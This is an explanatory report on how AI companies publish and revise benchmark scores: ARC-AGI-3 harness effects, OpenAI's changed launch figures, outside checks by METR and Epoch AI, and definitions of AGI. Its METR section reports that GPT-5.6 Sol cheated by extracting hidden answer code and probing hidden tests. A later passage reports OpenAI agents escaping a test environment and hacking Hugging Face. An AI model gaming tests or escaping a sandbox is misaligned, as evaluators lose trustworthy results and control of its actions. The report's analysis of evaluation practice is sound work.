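The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), another paper on game-playing systems, gives the formula for a completed level as

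level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets 25%. An unfinished level gets zero. Each level's weight is its number, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29%. No game's score can exceed 100%, and the benchmark score is the average over the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

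### Twelve runs of one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this "compaction") instead of cutting off their beginning.

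| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

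The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Runs with more reasoning usually cost less, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. Without hidden reasoning, the model may work through the problem in its visible notes, which that harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of the work in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. This explanation is a guess, and chance may have contributed.

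### The comparison with 7.8%

OpenAI listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The two lower scores came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but did not say explicitly that the other models had used a different one.

With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Nobody had published a score for Sol on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. In an online discussion on launch day, Ted Sanders of OpenAI conceded that the launch comparison was not like for like and guessed that Sol would score roughly 30% with those settings. His guess may be a little high, because the same settings had multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9, and a similar increase from 7.8% would give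 about 22%.

A reader in that discussion quoted a footnote that included the 30% estimate. By 5 September, OpenAI's post no longer included the estimate, although it was the most useful information there for comparing the two models.

Astra's lead over Sol was therefore about 55 points in the Standard harness and perhaps 70 to 78 in OpenAI's, instead of the 92 in the table. Unlike xAI's chart for Grok 3, the mixed comparison did not change the models' ranking, because Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is more than double Opus 5's score. But it exaggerated an already very large advance, and the press repeated it. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

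### The case for each harness

OpenAI had objected to the standard test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. Games can last much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game.

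When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so the score with both features is a better guide for customers to what the product can do.

The Standard harness is better suited to comparing models, because no company can raise its score by building better memory software. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. When the benchmark launched, the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports one reason. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using a harness that engineers had handcrafted for it, so much of the intelligence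 behind the score was theirs. At the time, every leading model scored below 1% on the benchmark.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said in July that he considered general settings fair if every customer could use them, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

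A common harness isn't necessarily neutral either. The Decoder asks whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the test may have understated Sol's performance relative to Opus 5's. But OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol didn't prove that Sol was ahead, because it came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones. The semi-private games seem to be harder, since Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public games in the same harness.

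ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is the best solution available. But outsiders still can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check what the model carries from one move to the next.

### Parity with the median finisher

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, made the claim of human parity in a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement. He said that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Both figures come from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run.

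ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and did not select them for skill at puzzles. They each attempted about nine games, with one try per game, in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid each person over $100, plus $5 for every game they completed.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. In the published records for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

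Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness was therefore probably already better than the average tester's score, though the two figures cover different games. With the adapter, Astra also did better than the typical person who finished a level, which is a harder standard. The choice of harness matters much more for this second comparison than for the first.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median, because one lucky early choice could decide the old figure. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a good result on one level could make up for a poor one on another. A model can therefore get a perfect score despite taking somewhat more actions than the median on one level, if it recovers the lost points on others, although ARC Prize interprets a perfect score as matching the median on every level.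 Both changes made the human standard easier to meet, but they came months before Astra's launch, so they weren't made to help OpenAI.

Only two people finished the last level of the public games bp35 and sp80, and last levels carry the most weight. But an error in one game's baseline would have little effect on the average, and Astra's margin is wide enough that it would probably still be ahead on most levels with a somewhat stricter baseline.

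A more serious problem is that counting actions ignores time spent thinking. Someone who has 90 minutes and earns $5 for each completed game has good reason to try a few moves and see what happens. A model that reasons at length before every move will use fewer actions, even if a person would reach the solution sooner. The participants also had no scratch pad, while both harnesses let Astra keep written notes.

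The human participants couldn't write and run code, and neither could Astra in these runs. ARC Prize tested Astra separately in PRO-LONG, a harness with a code sandbox, where the model wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with its human scores.

People were also much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per attempted game, or $18 with the bonus. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game.

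Training is harder to assess. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers had probably trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. It cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour codes although they weren't in the prompt. A developer could similarly produce practice games from the 25 public ones. OpenAI's footnote denies only that the harness changes targeted the benchmark and doesn't address the model's training. Simple memorization of the semi-private games is unlikely, since it should have produced good scores in both harnesses.

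The result still contradicted the benchmark designers' prediction that even an AI system able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. ARC Prize found that once leading models understood a game's rules, they usually played it about as efficiently as people. The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

### Figures that changed after publication

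OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies. OpenAI first told her that a software bug had caused the withdrawal, then that an internet outage had caused it, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

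The table adds OpenAI's figures from a copy of the post stored on 5 September.

| Figure | First version (%) | Late afternoon, 3 September (%) | 4 September (%) | 5 September (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
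| ExploitBench on recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. On the remaining 41, Fable 5.1's successive scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 problems, so its lead went from four problems to eight, then to six and back to four.

The revised figures change how strongly the lead suggests that Astra is better. The most favourable case for Astra is that it solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, plus the extra ones. If the two models were equally good, and only one of them solved each of four problems, the chance that it was the same model every time would be one in eight. For eight problems, it would be one in 128. The version of the post online late that afternoon therefore gave strong evidence that Astra was better at these problems, while the first version and the copy from 5 September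 give only weak evidence.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were "our best estimate of available model performance". A difference of four problems between two runs is believable, but such variation doesn't explain why the company replaced a published figure for a rival's model three times.

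Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that OpenAI might have rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known in the industry as benchmaxxing. Two of the changes could fit that suspicion. Astra's score on one coding test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. The published post instead gave the best result at any effort level. The FrontierMath changes don't fit the suspicion, because only other models' scores changed.

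Reuel and Hardy's criticism of the hallucination benchmark, an internal OpenAI test, is easier to support. They found hardly any details about it in the model's system card, the document that should explain such tests, and not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate a standard error or judge whether 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance. The term "hallucination rate" can also mislead, because different tests can produce very different figures. On another test, Artificial Analysis measured Astra's rate at 51%, down from 92% for Sol, as TNW reports.

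Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, defended the late changes. He told Forlini that a score belongs to a particular model version, configuration, harness and grading method, and that all of these are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. This explains differences between a draft and the published post well, but it explains changes to the scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because those models were already on sale. Chen also wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a figure.

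OpenAI partly did this for ExploitBench, where a model has to exploit software flaws from the previous three months. In a footnote in the later copy, OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a 300-turn limit that customers wouldn't face, and says Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. But OpenAI had told Forlini that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Together, these explanations suggest that the version customers could buy would score between 5.5% and 11.5%.

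Some edits helped competitors. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%, and kept both changes. A copy of OpenAI's post stored on 10 September also lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, up one problem from five days earlier. By then the post no longer contained the largest changes in Astra's favour. The edits look more like careless bookkeeping than a plan to mislead, though the version with the most flattering figures was online when the announcement first became widely readable.

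### Which results OpenAI chose to print

OpenAI's 5 September table has 40 rows, 27 of which include a score for at least one other company's model. Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one and trails in five, so OpenAI included some results that were unfavourable to its new model. The five rows where it trails include Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against Fable 5.1's 65.0%, and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, where it got 61.2 against 65.7. On that index, Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

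The other 13 rows compare Astra only with OpenAI's earlier model or with no other model. Several of these are internal tests that outsiders can't run. OpenAI explains the missing comparisons in three rows by noting that Anthropic's Fable models refused most of the questions. That is a fair reason for omitting Fable, but not Opus 5 or Google's Gemini.

Every row of the table, including GPQA Diamond, reports the highest score at any effort level. If effort made no difference and scores varied only by chance, taking the best of six settings would raise a score by about 1.3 standard errors. On ARC-AGI-3, taking the best effort level added 1.3 percentage points over the maximum-effort run, while changing the harness added 37. Selection among effort levels was a much smaller problem than the harness change, and OpenAI disclosed it more clearly.

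### The GPT-6.2 launch in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put much more emphasis on cost. It reported that the new Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. Its charts plot scores against cost, a comparison that readers of xAI's Grok 3 chart had needed.

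The settings still differed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran its own model at "xhigh" effort and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum, which gives Fable its best chance of a high score but also its highest cost. A review in the AI newsletter thezvi mocked the choice and described OpenAI's charts as somewhat selected. It also reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index at maximum effort, while at xhigh the leading models were tied at 62. Much of Fable's cost on the chart may therefore have added very little to its score, and a comparison at xhigh would probably have shown a smaller cost saving for OpenAI's model.

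Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which another model had substituted for Fable. If Fable's score was near 60%, full marks on all nine would have added about three points, too few to close the gap.

OpenAI continued to use internal tests, including a second version of GDPval. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models it had tested, 6.2 points above the previous Astra. Some of its charts included only OpenAI's models. The company had become more open about cost but still used unequal settings and private benchmarks.

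The charts that thezvi lists do not include ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize had measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.0% on it with the adapter, at a cost of $4,100. With the Standard harness, the model scored 70.3% at a cost of $24,200. Other companies had nearly caught up by then. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

That page has one ARC-AGI-3 column and doesn't name the harness. It lists the first Astra at 99.95% alongside Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, so the benchmark's own organizers now present the same misleading comparison as OpenAI's table. ARC Prize does label the two harnesses in its detailed announcements, which show that the gap between models can depend on the harness. GPT-6.2 Sol was less than two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, at 98.2%, but more than 15 points behind with the Standard harness, at 54.9%.

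## How often outsiders check company scores, and how reliable the checks are

Outsiders examined the launches described so far closely because they were prominent, so these launches are a poor guide to how often outsiders check an ordinary company score. Two surveys from 2026 cover many more models, though neither measures that rate directly.

### Nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, taken from leaderboards, common testing software and community contributions. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

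The one party was usually an outsider, so the 98.2% figure is not the share of company claims that went unchecked. A leaderboard that tests hundreds of small models adds hundreds of pairs with a single source, although no company may have made a claim about those models. The share with a company as the only source was highest for agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, at 15.1%, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

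A better measure is the share of company-published scores that outsiders have also measured. Reuel and colleagues give figures for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Companies had reported scores for 18 of the 401 models in the database, and outsiders had also tested 12 of those 18. This two-thirds share is probably higher than usual, since MMLU-Pro is public and easy to run.

The database also misses some outside checks, which makes them look rarer than they are. It lists FrontierMath among the benchmarks for which only OpenAI had reported a GPT-5 score, but Epoch AI had published one too. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right in only 77.4% of a sample of 200. If it treats one benchmark as two, a company's score and an outsider's can end up in separate entries.

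In 94 of 181 groups of comparable scores reported by several organizations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. This is a poor estimate of how often companies exaggerate, because a group can consist entirely of outside scores. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, and on a 30-question test a difference of two questions exceeds it. Some of the disagreements may not be real. One organization reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but they may have tested different models, since the name covers models of very different sizes.

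Companies and outsiders had both reported scores for 180 pairs. The company entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, mainly the temperature and the maximum reply length, while the outside entries contained 16.6%. These figures cover only what reached the database. Developers often put settings in footnotes or separate documents, as Google did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and an automatic import can miss them. Still, someone who compares scores on a website usually won't see the settings, whether the company or an outsider ran the test.

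### Forty reports on open-weight models

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined how developers obtain the scores for rival models that they print beside their own. The study randomly sampled 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports linked in a widely used software library for open-weight models. In eight reports, the developers reran all the rival models under one setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rival scores from elsewhere. The other ten mostly left the source unclear.

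The study's detailed results show more retesting than those totals suggest. In 19 of the 22 reports that copied scores, the developers had also rerun some rivals themselves. Counting these partial reruns, at least 28 of the 40 reports included some rerun scores. A table that mixes copied and rerun scores can still mislead readers unless the developer labels them.

Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party. The standard was low, since the report on Mistral 7B met it by mentioning an independent human evaluation. Anyone can download these models and test them later, but a report written for a model's release can't include those results. The count therefore shows that developers rarely present outside evidence at launch, but it doesn't show how often outsiders eventually check.

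The sample has no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and about a quarter of the reports date from 2020 to 2022. It also leaves out 80 model designs with no linked paper. Those designs are the least documented, so reporting across all open-weight models is probably worse. Two language models read and classified the reports, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. A script confirmed that their quotations were genuine, but no person has checked the classifications. The first two models agreed on 82% to 93% of reports for these three questions, so each count could be off by a few reports.

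### How outside tests understate a model

Outside testers can score a model too low if their prompts and settings don't bring out its full ability. Epoch AI measured the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, plus or minus three points, over 16 runs, while Anthropic had announced 65%. That gap is several times larger than any in Epoch AI's later comparison of eight models. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperature settings.

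The interface used to connect to a model can also affect its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with a user, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. MiniMax has an interest in reporting such a difference, but the problem is plausible. A common interface, like a common harness, may therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

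Open-weight models also need a company to host them. To test how much the choice of host affects scores, Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs. GLM-4.6, which it tried with 15 hosts, scored around 80% with Together and Fireworks but below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

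Hosting errors lowered these scores, so they don't mean that the model reasoned half as well on some computers. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, returned empty replies or cut answers short, and Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the error remained after up to three retries. A model that gets 80% of its completed answers right scores only 40% if half of its answers are lost. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes benchmark results, so the experiment shows how much a careless run can lower a score rather than how inaccurate Epoch AI's usual scores are.

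Faults are harder to notice when the model's answers still look normal. When Epoch AI accessed OpenAI's gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, Amazon's hosting service didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who ran only the "high" setting would have had no obvious sign of the fault.

Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models, so errors are most likely just after a launch, when people most want an independent score. The developer's own service is a useful reference, but evaluators may avoid it when they need to keep their questions private.

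Sometimes an outside test reveals progress that the company's test did not show. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reproducing OpenAI's 59% would have confirmed that the score was accurate without revealing the improvement.

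### Money, access and the right to publish

Independent evaluators often rely on support from the companies they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. OpenRouter donated the credits Epoch AI used to run experiments on OpenRouter's platform, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

Access can make an evaluator more dependent on a developer than money does. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers can't see. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR had accepted the same condition for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

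METR says that both it and OpenAI understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review led to no changes in its conclusions. The published post partly supports this, since it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. But METR also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

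Such terms are hard for outsiders to judge because they rarely see the contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate models, including METR and Epoch AI. They know these arrangements well, though some of their employers could benefit from more demand for outside assessments.

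### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person, not by how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

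P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

When a model passes most of the longest tasks, a handful of results can add days to the estimate. If k is 1, a model that completes 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours. At 80% the horizon is 32 hours, and at 95% it is 152 hours. The higher values are far longer than any task in the test.

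GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. In one it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
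| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The usual rule of counting exploits as failures probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with programming work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval is very wide. The wording of the prompts and instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

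The choice affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. The 11.3-hour estimate puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the independent evaluation depended partly on the company's own figures.

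### Which remedies would catch which faults

No single remedy would have caught all the problems in these cases:

| Remedy | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Memorized answers and models fitted to a public test | Unequal attempts or different harnesses |
| Published logs of each answer | Empty replies, grading errors and many kinds of cheating | Tests whose results the developer never released |
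| Rerunning rivals in one harness | Mixed comparisons, such as xAI's chart for Grok 3 | A harness that suits one company's models |
| Notes on revised scores | Unexplained changes, as in the GPT-6 Astra announcement | Errors in the new figure |
| Standard reporting forms | Missing settings or details about human participants | Inaccurate answers on the form |

An evaluator can't keep its test questions private and also publish full logs, because the logs reveal the questions. It can publish the logs for a few sample questions and let a trusted outsider inspect the rest, but most readers then have to rely on the outsider's word.

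Rerunning rivals' models is the most direct way to fix an unequal comparison. It is cheap on a short test but can be expensive on agentic benchmarks, as ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra showed. Türkoğlu accepts that developers sometimes can't run a rival's model and asks them to label any scores they copy. Labels and notes on revisions take almost no effort, so developers have little excuse for leaving them out.

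Reporting forms would make omissions easier to spot. In the study of three developers' reports on chemistry and biology tests, at least one report fully or partly provided 16 of the STREAM standard's 23 applicable items, so most items are practical to disclose. But Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro provided at most five of the 19 that applied to any one test, and no report fully described how the developer elicited the model's best performance.

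A complete form doesn't mean that the test was good, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present it as proof of quality. Low completeness scores can mislead too. The median benchmark in their database had only 10.7% of the desired information, but they had matched automatically generated descriptions to just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because most benchmarks lacked a matched description.

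None of the remedies in the table would stop a company from publishing only its best results. To rule that out, the company would have to announce its tests and settings before seeing the results, a practice called preregistration. The database has a field for a link to such a plan, but that field was empty for every benchmark.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers have some good reasons for not publishing everything. The chemistry and biology study suggests that details of elicitation could help attackers or have commercial value, and that publishing questions could lead to contamination. METR also considers it reasonable for companies to check outside reports for trade secrets. Disclosure can also hurt marketing. Türkoğlu notes that a claim labelled as untested looks weaker than one with no label, and the same is probably true of a score labelled as the best of several runs.

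Security is a convincing reason to withhold prompts that draw out knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts a model had on a mathematics contest. A company may want to protect a custom harness, but it can still state the reasoning effort, the number of runs and which rival scores it copied. Google and OpenAI have both disclosed such details without obvious harm.

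The study recommends that developers show any details that do need protection to an independent third party, which would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. The third party would need protection from pressure by the developer. For safety audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also let companies correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with METR fell short of that standard because it gave OpenAI a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

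## What it means to say AI is not human-level in all areas

A common reply to claims of human-level ability is that AI is not human-level in all areas. That was probably true of every AI system on sale in late 2026, but it is a weaker statement than it sounds. "Human-level in all areas" is a universal claim, so a single exception makes it false. If m(a) is a model's performance in area a and h(a) is the human standard there, the claim is

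m(a) ≥ h(a) for every area a

and anyone who denies it is committed only to

m(a) < h(a) for at least one area a

The statement "AI is not human-level in all areas" can be true of machines with almost nothing in common. It is true of a pocket calculator, and it would also be true of a model that beat the best experts in 99 areas out of 100 but couldn't reliably count the objects in a photograph.

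### What the denial establishes

Saying that AI is not human-level in all areas does rule out one mistake, inferring from high scores on a few tests that AI matches humans in general. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a leaderboard page for a very hard exam the firm helped create, warns that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI, or even an ability to do research independently.

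Saying that AI is not human-level in all areas doesn't show how far it falls short. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, about double the previous best, according to the newsletter thezvi. Physical skill is an obvious area in which AI might fall short of humans, but the newsletter gives no human score, so it is unclear how far the model is from human performance.

Saying that AI is not human-level in all areas also does not show how long that will remain true. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in early 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the less favourable of its two harnesses.

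An AI system can also be economically important without being human-level in all areas. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. A missing ability matters to an employer only if the job needs it, and many jobs need only a few of the things people can do.

An AI system that is below human level in some areas can still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and from one that can attack power grids, and they say either could arrive before AGI. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

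### Which people, which areas, which conditions

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age by asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?", as well as under what conditions and with what tools or memory. Different answers can reverse the conclusion about whether AI outperforms humans, as they did for GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

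Most people would fail a test that required them to match the median adult in every area, and nobody would pass if the standard were the best expert in each field. If a test covered ten unrelated abilities, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median in all ten. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed normal distributions, one adult in 11 would reach the median in all ten.

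The number of areas also matters. With 100 abilities and the same correlation, only one adult in 101 would reach the median in all of them. A critic who keeps dividing ability into narrower areas will therefore eventually find an exception, for people as well as machines. The universal claim is informative only if someone fixes the list of areas before looking at the results.

### Four definitions of AGI

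Formal definitions of AGI differ on these questions. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about when AGI will arrive, requires better performance than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

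| Definition | Human standard | Areas | Does one shortfall rule out AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Anyone who can learn the skill | Any skill people can learn | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work | No |

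Because OpenAI's definition covers only "most" work, a model could meet it while doing one job badly, unless that job makes up a very large share of all work. The same failure would keep the model from meeting any of the other three definitions. But OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, whereas two of the other definitions do.

One system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that kept extensive notes might outdo top professionals in every desk job but be unable to remember anything without them. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard but not Hendrycks and colleagues'. A digital equivalent of one well-educated adult with no professional training would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard but not the Institute's.

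ARC Prize's definition is about learning, so a model that already knew every profession but needed a million examples to learn a new card game would not meet it. Whether a model learns "as efficiently" as a person also depends on what the evaluator counts. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the people who finished a level, but it cost far more per game than a human participant. ARC Prize also says that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if priced as electricity. That makes the gap look enormous, but it compares the retail price of computing with the cost of energy alone.

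### GPT-5's score, ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI* is the only one of the four with published scores by ability. Its 33 authors started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. They divided intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each and adapted the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

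| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
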